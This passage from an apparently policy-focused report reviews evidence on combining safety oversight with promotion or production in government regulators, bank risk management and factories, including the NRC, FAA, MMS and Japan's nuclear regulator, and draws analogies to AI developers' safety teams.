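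Carrigan also tested whether mixing other kinds of work lowers scores, by looking at agencies that ran each of six other types of programme alongside different work. Only agencies that mixed in services provided directly by federal employees scored significantly lower, by 11 points, and he concluded that mixing does not lower scores in general. The evidence for that conclusion is limited, because agencies that combined lending or formula grants with other work scored 7 to 8 points lower, not far from the gap for regulators, and the estimates were too uncertain to rule out no difference. Regulation may be unusually hard to combine with other duties, or Carrigan may have had too few agencies to detect the same problem elsewhere.

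Poor performance can also change an agency's structure. Carrigan points out that if the government had broken up the worst mixed regulators, the remaining ones would make the group look better than it was, and the true gap would be larger than the one he measured. But lawmakers may also give an agency two jobs because the work is intertwined and difficult. For example, the officials who lease the seabed and those who inspect the rigs might need the same geological data. Such an agency could score poorly even if it were split.

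### When an agency helps and restrains the same people

Carrigan's first explanation for the gap was confusion about priorities. In federal staff surveys from 2006 and 2008, 29% of employees in mixed regulators strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32% elsewhere. Agencies where more staff strongly agreed tended to have higher results scores. But when Carrigan took the survey answers into account, the gap shrank only from 9.5 points to 8.2. When he compared agencies within the same department, the answers no longer predicted performance. Confusion seems to explain a small part of the gap, and poor performance could cause some of the confusion, since staff in a struggling agency may lose track of its goals.

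Carrigan's 2018 article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, comes closer to an explanation. It looks at how many programmes an agency runs and how those programmes affect the people they target. Agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to both support and restrain the same people. Employees in that position were less sure how their work fitted the agency's priorities, which helped explain the weaker results. Carrigan gives the example of the Social Security Administration, which had worked well until it began evaluating disability claims in the late 1970s. This put its staff in conflict with clients who had previously supported them.

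On this account, the number of jobs an agency has matters less than whether they conflict. An agency that lends money to farmers and inspects bridges can be generous to the farmers and strict with the bridge owners. An agency that promotes an industry and polices the same companies has to choose between those jobs every time it deals with one of them. A government office that helped AI developers find customers and also tested their models would have that problem, whereas one that tested models and ran an unrelated research grant would not.

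Even so, Carrigan does not recommend splitting every agency with a conflict. He repeats his argument about coordination in a formal model, *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), and in his 2017 book. But lawmakers cannot tell from his statistics which agencies the argument applies to. The budget office re-rated only some programmes each year, so he could not follow an agency's scores as its duties changed.

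### Do programme ratings measure safety?

The results score shows whether a programme met its goals, so how closely it tracks safety depends on those goals. A mine regulator that aims to inspect 95% of mines each year and inspects 96% should score well, even if its inspectors are too rushed to notice a failing roof. If its goal were fewer deaths per thousand miners, the score would be much closer to a measure of safety, although one bad accident could ruin it. Federal regulation also covers matters such as pensions, where a failure costs people money but rarely injures anyone. The Cato Institute's reviewer notes that a regulator could even score well by efficiently protecting established companies from competition.

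The evidence behind the scores was often thin. Heinrich (2012) examined what 95 programmes in the Department of Health and Human Services submitted for their ratings. Among programmes that offered any evidence, most of the evidence was internal and qualitative, and about half of the programmes did not compare their performance with similar programmes. Careless scoring would not by itself create a gap between mixed regulators and other agencies, because random errors would affect both groups alike and make a real difference harder to detect. Errors that depended on an agency's structure would be more serious, for example if examiners had pushed mixed regulators to adopt harder goals. Carrigan thinks this unlikely, because examiners rated programmes one at a time and the two halves of a mixed agency may have had different examiners.

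Politics affected the scores more clearly. The ratings were a project of George W. Bush's administration, and Carrigan found that a large shift towards conservative preferences, about the distance between the Departments of Labor and the Interior, was associated with a score 11 points higher, a larger gap than the one he attributes to mixed duties. He controlled for agencies' political preferences, but the experts who rated those preferences had mostly judged whole departments, so the Labor Department's mine safety and employee benefits agencies received the same political score. *Government Reform, Political Ideology, and Administrative Burden* (2013) reports that managers in liberal agencies were more likely than those in conservative agencies to say that the ratings took significant time and effort.

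Newer data could improve on this. *Obtaining Comparable Measures of Organizational Performance* (Krause and Lewis, 2025) develops performance measures that are comparable across US agencies, and an earlier version covered 139 agencies from 2002 to 2022. With a record that long, researchers could compare the same agency before and after it gained or lost a duty. For now, Carrigan's work provides reasonable evidence that mixed regulators are worse at meeting their stated goals, and much weaker evidence that they allow more accidents.

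### Risk officers in banks

Banks are a useful comparison because they employ some people to take risks for profit and others to restrain them, and publicly traded US banks have to disclose a good deal about both. The chief risk officer, who oversees risk across the whole company, usually leads the second group. Like an AI developer's head of safety, this officer may have to tell a more powerful colleague to give up revenue now to avoid a loss that may never come.

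*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) studied 72 US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. It used an index with six components to measure how strong and independent each bank's risk management was each year. Four components describe the risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid people in the company, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two describe the board's risk committee: whether any of its independent directors had financial experience, and whether it met more often than average.

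Ellul and Yerramilli measured danger mainly by tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about a dozen days. From 1995 to 2010 the average fall was 4.7%. Banks with a risk management index one standard deviation higher had tail risk 5.4% to 13.2% lower the following year, depending on the method, which means losing about 4.1% to 4.4% on a bad day instead of 4.7%. In 2007 and 2008, banks whose index had been one standard deviation higher before the financial crisis had 10.6% lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against applying the crisis figures to ordinary years.

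One of Ellul and Yerramilli's crisis results was less robust. Banks with strong risk management seemed to own fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, which would have shown that their risk officers were doing their job. But the effect shrank and lost statistical significance when Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for the possibility that the very largest banks behave differently.

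Cautious banks may both avoid risk and hire powerful risk officers, so Ellul and Yerramilli's main result could arise even if the officers do not reduce risk themselves. They deal with part of this problem by comparing each bank with itself in different years, which removes any permanent difference in culture and is how they reach the 13.2% figure. But a bank's attitude can also change. After a fright, the board might cut the bank's risks and promote its risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests for this and concluded that changing attitudes could not explain the whole result, though they accept that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

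They also looked at what banks did after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. The banks that suffered most did not strengthen their risk management most, which they should have done if banks learned from their losses. Over the following decade, their risk management was weaker than that of other banks. This suggests that some banks keep their appetite for risk even after heavy losses, and that having a strong risk officer depends partly on whether the organisation wants one.

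The index measures power because the title of risk officer alone is not very informative. By Ellul and Yerramilli's definition, only 40% of these banks had a risk officer in 1994, but all of them did by 2008, so having one could no longer distinguish the banks that came through the crisis well from those that did not.

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined whom the risk officer reported to at 372 US banks in 2006, and compared the banks' share returns and return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' capital) from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board of directors did significantly better than the others, and those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. Most of the other measures of risk governance, including having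 a dedicated risk committee and having the risk officer among the top executives, made no significant difference.

Their explanation is that a chief executive and a risk officer can want different things. A dominant chief executive may increase growth while markets are rising and cause large losses when they fall, and a risk officer who works for that chief executive is badly placed to object. Hopkins gives the same reason for having an independent safety line in industrial companies.

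The finding is the closest these studies come to a direct test of the reporting line, but it comes from a single crisis and measures how well shareholders did. Because the governance data were collected before the crisis, losses in the crisis cannot have caused the reporting lines. However, boards that asked to hear from the risk officer directly may also have been more careful in other ways. Aebi and colleagues also suggest that boards themselves had pushed banks to maximise shareholders' wealth before the crisis, and so to take the risks that later went wrong. If so, a direct line to the board would help only where the board wanted to hear bad news. They acknowledge too that a strict risk officer could have lowered returns during the boom, so the same reporting line might have looked like a mistake in 2005.

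The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required publicly traded bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It compared the change in risk at banks that the law forced to act with the change at banks that already complied. In a separate test, it compared banks just above each threshold with banks just below it. Because the law required these changes, a bank's own caution is much less likely to explain the result.

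Neither the committee nor the officer reduced risk, and the first method produced weak evidence that appointing a risk officer increased it. Banks did become less risky after the law passed, but those that had to create the new posts did not improve more than those that already had them. The average bank's annual filing used the word "risk" 170 times in 2005 and 322 times in 2015.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues discuss earlier research with similar findings. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found that banks that hired a risk officer between 1995 and 2010 went on to use more derivatives. They attributed this to "moral licensing", the tendency of people who have done something responsible to feel freer to take chances afterwards. An AI developer that appoints a head of safety could also take more risks if its product teams assume that someone else is now being careful.

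The Dodd-Frank study can still be consistent with Ellul and Yerramilli's. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much standing the risk officer had, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured whether a bank had an executive with "risk" in the job title. A bank can satisfy the law by appointing someone whom the traders ignore. The law also required the officer to report to both the chief executive and the risk committee, but Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not tell from public filings whether this happened. Their second test applies only to banks near the size thresholds, and the act changed so many other rules at once that they could have missed a modest effect. Still, the Dodd-Frank study has the stronger design for showing cause and effect, and it gives little support to the idea that creating a safety post is enough.

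### Factories that manage safety and production together

The best evidence for integration in companies comes from factories. *Is Safe Production an Oxymoron?* (Mark Pagell, Anthony Veltri and colleagues, 2014), a set of case studies, argued that a plant can be both safe and productive if it manages safety and production together. *Managing safety and operations* (Tompa, Robson and colleagues, including Pagell and Veltri, 2016) tested this idea on nearly 200 manufacturers in Ontario. It examined whether each plant had practices directed at both worker safety and operations, which it called a joint management system. For example, a plant might use its production meetings to review injuries and output together and change the process to improve both.

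The researchers questioned a safety manager and an operations manager at each organisation. According to the trade publication OHS Insider, they sorted the organisations into four groups: those where both managers gave joint management a high score, those where neither did, those where only the safety manager did, and those where only the operations manager did. They then compared each organisation's injury claims, using data from the provincial insurance board, with the average for its industry. To assess operational performance, they asked how each organisation compared with its competitors on cost, quality, delivery and flexibility.

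Organisations where both managers reported joint management had better safety and operational results than those where neither did. They were as safe as organisations where only the safety manager gave a high score, and performed better commercially. They did as well commercially as those where only the operations manager gave a high score, and were safer on some measures. Tompa and colleagues reported no penalty to either safety or operations. *Employers that focus on both operations and safety don’t have to sacrifice*, from the Institute for Work & Health, where Tompa and Robson work, adds that they found no synergy either. Joint management did not make an organisation safer than one that put safety first.

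This result is more modest than supporters of integration sometimes claim, but it counts against the view that safety must always reduce production. The injury claims make it more convincing because they come from insurance records, not from the managers who described the practices. The operational results are less convincing because they rely on managers' own opinions of how their companies compared. In *Workplaces that focus on both operations and safety can succeed at both*, the institute also cautions that people may have misremembered their practices or described them too favorably, and that the results may not apply outside Ontario manufacturing.

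Generally good management could also explain the pattern. A competent plant manager might maintain the machines, train the staff, meet delivery dates and hold joint meetings, and the meetings might contribute very little. Having few injuries and healthy profits could also give a plant more time for coordination, rather than result from it. A convincing test would follow plants for several years after they adopted joint management, preferably with adoption dates staggered at random.

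In a related 2015 paper, Pagell, Klassen and colleagues asked whether safety and operational effectiveness are contradictory and looked at the roles of routines and relational coordination (roughly, how well people in different jobs share goals and information). All five authors also worked on the Ontario study published in 2016, so the two papers are better read as one line of research than as independent confirmation.

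But some of the same researchers later found that organisations with safer workplaces had lower odds of survival and shorter lifespans. Their study, *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (Pagell, Veltri and colleagues, 2020), covered more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years.

The two findings can both be true. The Ontario survey could only include companies that were still in business. If some plants spent heavily on safety and then went bankrupt, the survey would have missed them, and safety and production would look more compatible among the survivors than they are for companies in general. Ontario's managers also compared their performance with competitors', which doesn't measure whether a company will still exist in ten years.

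The Oregon result is hard to interpret. A company in financial trouble may cut its output and have fewer injuries because fewer people are working, which can make it look safer as it nears failure. A company that closes after two years has had little time to record injuries, so researchers have to take care not to mistake a short life for a safe one. Small companies also fail often, and many go years without an injury whatever their practices. Finally, the study compares safe employers with unsafe ones, not companies that integrate safety with those that separate it. It is still relevant here because it suggests that we cannot count on competition to reward safety. If customers and investors do not reward it, executives face pressure to spend less on it, whether the safety manager works inside the production department or outside it.

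### Common injuries and rare catastrophes

Researchers can study workplace injuries statistically because there are so many of them. In a hypothetical group of 200 factories, half adopt a practice that halves every kind of accident. Each of the others has three injuries a year and a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a major explosion. The factories without the practice would have about 300 injuries a year and those with it about 150. Researchers would need about 70 accidents across both groups to have an 80% chance of showing statistically that the practice works. They would have that many injuries in about two months, but it would take roughly 450 years to collect that many explosions.

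Nobody can wait long enough to compare explosions directly, and injuries are a guide to them only if the same practices prevent both. Cleaning the floor prevents falls but has no effect on a corroded pipe, and managers rewarded for a low injury rate may keep the floors clean and neglect the pipes. The Ontario study shows that joint management is compatible with fewer injuries, but it gives little reason to expect the same for accidents that happen at most once in the life of a plant. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that preventing those accidents will get the least attention.

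Tail risk has a milder version of this problem. A bank's dozen worst days of the year are worse than its average day, but most of them are nothing like the day a bank collapses. The results from 2007 and 2008 deserve more attention than their short period would suggest, because the financial crisis put many banks under severe strain at once, which is rare. But they provide less evidence than the number of banks implies, since all the banks were exposed to the same falling housing market.

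An AI developer could run the equivalent of the Ontario study on ordinary defects, such as agents deleting the wrong file, because it would see thousands of them. The developer would learn much less about whether it could prevent a model's first disastrous action.

### Mandates, reporting lines and daily coordination

Carrigan's results show how agencies perform when the law gives them both regulatory and other duties, but not how those agencies arranged their staff. One of these agencies might have had separate divisions that rarely spoke or a single team that did everything. His findings are therefore most useful to a government deciding which ministry or agency should test AI models, and less useful to a company deciding where to place its testers within the organization.

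Our only evidence on reporting lines is Aebi and colleagues' comparison of risk officers who report to the board with those who report to the chief executive. Ellul and Yerramilli's index, which often comes up in the same discussion, covers the risk officer's rank and pay and the activity of the board's committee, but not whom the officer reports to. Their work therefore supports giving the risk officer real standing, which a company could do under either reporting line. The Dodd-Frank study concerns whether the post exists at all.

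The Ontario research is about daily coordination. The organisations in it had both a safety manager and an operations manager, whose answers the researchers could compare, so joint management there did not mean abolishing the safety job or folding it into production. It looks more like the successful plastics companies in Lawrence and Lorsch's study, where people with different jobs kept their own outlook and worked closely together. The Ontario research did not test putting safety staff under the head of product, so a company that cites it to justify doing so is misapplying it.

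None of these studies sorted organisations by stop authority, meaning the power to halt a project over a manager's objection. Their measures, such as an agency's results score, a risk officer's salary and a plant's joint meetings, don't show whether anyone had that power or ever used it.

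## What happened when regulators lost the job of promoting an industry

Carrigan's statistics compare different agencies over the same few years. Another way to judge the effect of combined duties is to follow one agency as it loses a duty. The United States separated safety regulation from industry promotion in nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil, and Japan did the same in nuclear power. Before these reforms, each regulator had promoted its industry or worked inside a body that did. Since 2024 the US government has partly reversed two of the reforms.

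### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already made the country's nuclear weapons, to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations and to license those stations. In 1961 the commissioners partly separated the two jobs by having the licensing staff, who handled safety, report directly to them instead of to the general manager, who ran the development programmes. The commissioners themselves were still responsible for both jobs.

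Through the 1960s and early 1970s, as Carrigan recounts in his dissertation, critics alleged that the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) rules were too weak to prevent a disaster or limit the harm from a meltdown. At hearings that began in 1972, some of the AEC's own experts doubted that emergency cooling systems would work as well as the commission assumed. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 split the agency. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and inspection, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and the expansion of nuclear power. Safety was one reason for the split. Another was the 1973 oil embargo, which had made politicians eager for an agency devoted to new energy supplies.

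In March 1979, four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. President Carter's commission on the accident found that the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the NRC, and that the new agency had sometimes favoured the industry's convenience over safety. The NRC had inherited its regulatory staff from the AEC, and based on Biber's work on public agencies, we would expect people trained under the old duties to keep some of the old habits.

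Over the following decades US reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns, and none had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island. But after the 1979 accident the NRC also tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning, and the power companies set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants. These changes may have improved safety more than separating regulation from promotion did.

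The split also did not stop the NRC from worrying about a company's finances. In late 2001 it let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio run several weeks past the date by which NRC staff had wanted the reactor shut for inspection. Workers then found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced the decision.

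### The Federal Aviation Administration

The change at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was much smaller. Since 1958 the law had required the agency to promote civil aviation as well as regulate its safety. On 11 May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people aboard. A maintenance contractor had sent old oxygen generators, which can become extremely hot, as cargo without safety caps.

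The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines, blamed the contractor, the FAA, and ValuJet's supervision of the contractor. The board had recommended fire protection for cargo holds of this kind after a fire in 1988, but the FAA had decided that the benefits did not justify the cost. Although that decision spared the industry an expense, it doesn't show that the FAA's duty to promote aviation was responsible, because US regulators without a promotional duty also weigh costs against benefits.

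In October 1996 Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation and made safety the agency's highest priority. The legislators who negotiated the final text said they wanted to address a public perception that the two duties conflicted, and did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions. No staff moved and no reporting line changed, so the reform is a test of whether changing the wording of a mandate is enough.

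Air travel became safer after 1996, as it had for decades before. Between a crash near Buffalo in February 2009 and a collision over Washington in January 2025, no accident killed more than one person aboard a US passenger airline. In the late 1990s the FAA, airlines and manufacturers also formed a joint team to study the most common causes of fatal crashes and agree on ways to prevent them. If that team helped, some of the improvement came from the regulator working more closely with the industry.

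The FAA could also be lenient after it lost its duty to promote aviation. In 2008 two of its inspectors told Congress that a supervisor had let Southwest Airlines fly dozens of aircraft that were overdue for mandatory crack inspections. Members of Congress blamed a programme under which the FAA treated airlines as its customers. The FAA's delegation of certification work to Boeing later raised similar doubts about the agency's independence.

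### Two explanations for the Gulf oil spill

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) was created to solve problems that separation had caused. Until 1982 the US Geological Survey collected royalties, the payments companies owe for oil taken from public property. It did this so badly that an independent panel thought the government was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Carrigan explains in *Reform in Real Time* that the panel partly blamed the agency's structure, because tax collection had never mattered much to an organisation of scientists. The Geological Survey also shared responsibility for offshore oil with the Bureau of Land Management, and a congressional committee complained that the division caused "neglect, duplication, and turf wars". James Watt, the Secretary of the Interior, responded by putting offshore leasing, safety and all royalty collection into a single new agency.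 The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, wanted him to combine even more.

Twenty-eight years later, the same combination of jobs looked like an obvious mistake. In May 2010, a month after the Deepwater Horizon explosion and with oil still flowing into the Gulf of Mexico, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the jobs divided among three offices. One bureau would lease the seabed, another would enforce safety and environmental rules, and an office elsewhere in the department would collect the revenue.

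President Obama's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling supported separating regulation from promotion in its January 2011 report. It argued that political demand for lease revenue and industry pressure for quick permits had often pushed MMS to favour development over safety. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the commission as saying that the agency had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation.

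According to the commission, MMS tried under several administrations to require companies to run a documented safety management system covering their contractors, but the industry objected, and the requirement took effect only after the spill. MMS also proposed collecting more data on offshore incidents, but abandoned the plan after the White House budget office accepted the industry's complaints about the cost. Companies therefore had no legal duty to report near misses or uncontrolled releases of oil and gas. Among comparable countries, the United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling but the lowest reported injury rate, which suggested to the commission that companies were failing to report many injuries.

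MMS was also short of money, as the budget for leasing, environmental work and regulation stayed flat or fell over twenty years in which deepwater production boomed. MMS did not require the pressure test that crews use to check whether a well is sealed, and the crew's misreading of that test contributed to the blowout. But the commission also warned against holding MMS alone responsible, in the passage reprinted as *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011).

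Carrigan thinks that MMS's combined duties do not adequately explain what went wrong. Its royalty staff were mostly business and tax specialists in Colorado, while its offshore engineers and inspectors worked around the Gulf. The two groups were so separate that they struggled to share production data, so the royalty staff seem unlikely to have persuaded inspectors to be less strict. Before the spill, critics mostly complained that the agency coordinated too little, and none of the bills to reorganise it proposed breaking it up.

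He puts more weight on what politicians and voters wanted. In 1995 Congress waived royalties on many new deepwater leases, although the technology to drill there safely did not yet exist. Between 1982 and 1995, MMS staff testified at 22 congressional hearings that dealt substantially with offshore regulation. Between 1996 and 2009, they testified at only one. In a 1990 Gallup poll, Americans who would put the environment ahead of economic growth outnumbered those who would do the reverse by nearly four to one. By early 2010 those favouring growth led by 15 percentage points. In that political climate, a regulator that tried to slow drilling would have had few allies, however it was designed.

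Carrigan's point about distance works well for royalties but does not apply to leasing, because the people who leased the seabed and those who regulated the drilling belonged to the same programme and worked in the same offices. The commission's complaint about the duty to develop offshore oil quickly was partly about them. But the commission's best examples involve outsiders. The industry and the White House budget office could have blocked the same rules if a separate safety agency had proposed them, and Congress could have kept that agency just as short of money.

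Political pressure and agency structure could have worked together at MMS. According to the Cato Institute's reviewer, Congress almost abolished the agency a little over a decade after creating it, and raising money then helped to secure its future. An agency that depends on revenue to survive has a reason to avoid slowing production, even if its accountants and inspectors have no contact. A separate safety agency would not have had that reason, though it might have found it harder to survive.

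The commission thought outside pressure was the deeper problem, so it recommended more than a split. It wanted a safety agency within the Interior Department that had its own legal powers. The president would appoint an engineer or other technical specialist to lead the agency for five or six years, with the Senate's consent. Fees from oil companies would fund its work. At the time, inspection fees covered only about 3% of the regulator's budget. The commission called Salazar's reorganisation a significant improvement but thought it would not fully protect safety staff from pressure to raise production and revenue. Congress never passed a law creating the agency the commission proposed.

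### What the offshore split changed

The royalty office opened in October 2010, within a few months of Salazar's order, because its staff already worked separately. Separating leasing from safety took a year longer, and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (leasing) and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (safety) opened in October 2011. A GAO audit the following year, which Carrigan summarises, found that they still shared a computer system and a New Orleans office. One senior official said that staff would still be able to "walk down the hall" to settle problems with colleagues in the other bureau. A task force had identified at least 49 ways the bureaus depended on each other, and officials had arranged to keep information moving between them.

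Carrigan concludes that the break-up was largely symbolic. He sees an advantage in this, because public concern about drilling faded within a year and a symbolic reform left the government free to return to its earlier priorities. His argument assumes that people's views in quiet years are a better guide than their views just after a disaster. But less than three weeks before the explosion, President Obama had said that modern oil rigs generally don't cause spills. If voters believed the same, their earlier support for drilling rested partly on a mistake.

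The word "symbolic" may also be too strong. The safety bureau gained its own director and budget, while its staff kept their daily contact with the leasing staff. This resembles the arrangement Lawrence and Lorsch found in the successful plastics companies. GAO's audit came too early to show whether the new director would use his independence.

GAO reported in 2016 that the safety bureau had made limited progress on long-standing weaknesses in its investigations, environmental compliance work and enforcement. A reform after the spill had made regional environmental compliance staff report to headquarters, and GAO criticised the bureau for making them answer to regional directors again. This recreated, inside the bureau, the kind of reporting line that people had hoped the split would end.

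The bureau's rules also changed with the presidency. It issued stricter requirements for controlling wells in 2016, loosened some of them in 2019 under President Trump, and tightened several again in 2023 under President Biden. The bureau was separate from the leasing bureau but not independent of the Secretary of the Interior, who oversaw both.

The split also had drawbacks. In 2026 the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, the order that reunited the bureaus, cited duplicated executives, support staff and computer systems, and the work of coordinating two organisations with overlapping staff. Interior officials had an interest in describing the old arrangement as wasteful, and the order gave no estimate of the time or money lost. The bureaus shared a computer system in 2012, so either they later moved to separate ones or the officials exaggerated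 the duplication.

### Japan's regulators before and after Fukushima

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactors melted down. By August the government had announced a plan to merge the agency with the Nuclear Safety Commission, an advisory body in the prime minister's Cabinet Office, and put the new regulator under the environment ministry. After further debate, parliament gave the regulator more independence than the government had proposed. The Nuclear Regulation Authority opened in September 2012. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent.

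A parliamentary inquiry under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician and former science adviser to the government, reported in July 2012. It called the Fukushima nuclear accident man-made and accused the regulators of serving the companies they were supposed to control, which economists call regulatory capture. The inquiry found that the safety agency and Tokyo Electric Power, which owned the plant, had both known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site could cause a total loss of power. The agency knew that the company had made no preparations for this but did not order any. It had also learned how American plants prepared, after the attacks of September 2001, for a sudden loss of power and cooling, but did not ask Japanese companies to do the same.

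The inquiry's evidence about the Nuclear Safety Commission suggests that moving the agency out of the economy ministry might not have prevented this. In the early 1990s the commission, which was then outside the ministry, decided that companies need not plan for a long loss of power, and then asked the companies themselves to write the justification. Its members had no duty to promote the industry, but they relied on the industry's knowledge and had little power to insist on anything. The inquiry warned that new names and new officials would not be enough.

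Besides moving the regulator, Parliament therefore gave the new authority the legal power to apply its latest standards to existing plants, which the old regulators had lacked. It also put restrictions on staff returning to ministries that promote nuclear power, so that officials would have less reason to please a future employer.

Japan had no reactors running for almost two years from September 2013, while companies worked to meet the authority's new standards and faced challenges in court. In November 2024 the authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. The old safety agency seems unlikely to have done this, but we cannot tell how much of the change came from separating regulation from promotion and how much from the authority's new powers or the public's reaction to the meltdown.

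### Putting the duties back together

Japan has since returned one decision to the economy ministry. Under a 2023 law, the ministry decides whether a reactor may operate beyond 40 years, while the Nuclear Regulation Authority checks the safety of ageing plants. One of the authority's five commissioners voted against the change.

In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its mission statement to include regulating efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear energy. In January 2025 the NRC adopted a statement that describes protecting the public by "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology. Neither the law nor the new statement makes the NRC responsible for selling reactors, as its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, effectively was. Supporters argue that a regulator concerned only with safety has no reason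 to avoid slow reviews, even when they keep harmful coal plants running.

President Trump added stronger pressure in May 2025, when he ordered the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, finish a broad rewrite of its rules by November 2026, and weigh the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. The following month he dismissed one of its commissioners. Biber's theory gives a reason to worry about the deadline, because it is much easier to check whether the NRC meets a deadline than how carefully it reviews an application. But a deadline could also lead the NRC to drop work that adds nothing to safety. It will be a long time before accident records can show whether the deadline has made reactors less safe, because most of the reactors in question have not been built.

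The Department of the Interior (2026) announced in April that it would merge the offshore bureaus, promising better coordination while keeping all existing protections. On 10 July Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order fully merging them into the Marine Minerals Administration, which both leases the seabed and inspects drilling. Royalty collection remains separate. In the order, Interior officials accepted that the royalty function had posed a conflict of interest, but argued that the 2010 disaster resulted mainly from companies' mistakes, not from MMS's structure.

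The National Commission traced the Deepwater Horizon blowout to mistakes by BP and its contractors. It listed nine decisions that increased the risk, only one of which the regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), had approved. But the commission also concluded that the government had failed to oversee the companies properly, and it called for fundamental reform of the regulator's structure.

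The officials have a better argument when they describe how the bureaus worked. The two already shared offices in several cities, and the safety rules adopted since 2010 remain in force. If Carrigan is right that the split changed little, merging the bureaus again should do little harm, but it should also save little. The safety staff certainly lose a director whose only job is safety. The new director is also responsible for leasing, and under the order the merged agency is expected to advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities. The order gives the director up to nine months to settle the agency's structure, including who has authority over safety enforcement, so the merger took effect before anyone had made a final decision about that authority.

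Congress has paid uneven attention. Some lawmakers seemed unfamiliar with the merger plan when it appeared, according to *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs*, an article on the Office of Rep. Huffman's website (2026). Two days before Burgum signed the order, senior Democrats asked GAO to investigate whether Interior was "collapsing the firewall" between development and safety (Northey and Stevenson, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026). *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that people who investigated offshore regulation after the 2010 spill have also warned of trouble.

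Staff shortages may matter as much as structure. *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) reports that both bureaus had lost scores of employees before the merger, and that the administration wanted to cut the new agency's funding while expanding oil and gas leasing. A smaller agency that must carry out about 12,000 inspections a year could save money by sharing staff between leasing and safety. It could also move inspectors to permit work whenever lease sales fell behind.

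### Why the comparisons are weak

Governments usually reform a regulator just after something has gone badly wrong. The next few years would probably look better with or without the reform, because companies are frightened, insurers ask more questions and inspectors pay closer attention. Carrigan shows how quickly such attention can fade. The *New York Times* and *Washington Post* published 20 articles mentioning offshore oil or gas in March 2010 and more than 200 in May, but by August the number was approaching its usual level.

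Other things also change when an agency is split. In the three years after the Gulf spill, the US government stopped deepwater drilling for months, imposed new rules on well design and blowout preventers, and required companies to run safety management systems. It also gave every offshore worker the authority to stop dangerous work. The administration asked Congress for a 36% increase in the regulator's budget, and oil companies built equipment to cap a leaking well. If drilling has become safer since then, any of these measures might explain it better than splitting one agency into three.

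Here too, major accidents are so rare that it is hard to tell whether safety has improved. Offshore operations in US waters spilled about 121,000 barrels from 1975 to 2009, and the 2010 disaster released more than 40 times as much. If a spill on that scale happens about once every 35 years, there would have been a 63% chance of getting through the 16 years since 2010 without another one, even if nothing had improved.

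Smaller accidents are a better test of the reforms. The National Commission counted 79 cases between 1996 and 2009 in which crews in the Gulf lost control of a well, or five to six a year. If the reforms had halved that rate, about seven years of later data would have given researchers an 80% chance of detecting the change. They would need to adjust for the number of wells drilled, and they still could not tell which reform caused the change.

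The 2026 merger did not follow a disaster, so researchers could compare inspections, penalties and losses of well control before and after July 2026 without having to allow for changes in how a frightened industry behaves. But staff cuts and a larger leasing programme have come at the same time, so it would still be hard to isolate the effect of putting leasing and safety under one director.

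## What happened when safety work moved into security agencies

Unlike a regulator that also promotes an industry, a security agency usually has no reason to go easy on it. It also often wants the same things as a safety agency, such as strong walls, reliable staff and a plan for emergencies. But safety and security staff treat information differently, and after an attack a government may demand much more security work from people who already have other duties. The United States faced this in 2003, when it moved the Coast Guard and the Federal Emergency Management Agency into the new Department of Homeland Security, which was created to prevent terrorism.

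### Where the methods conflict

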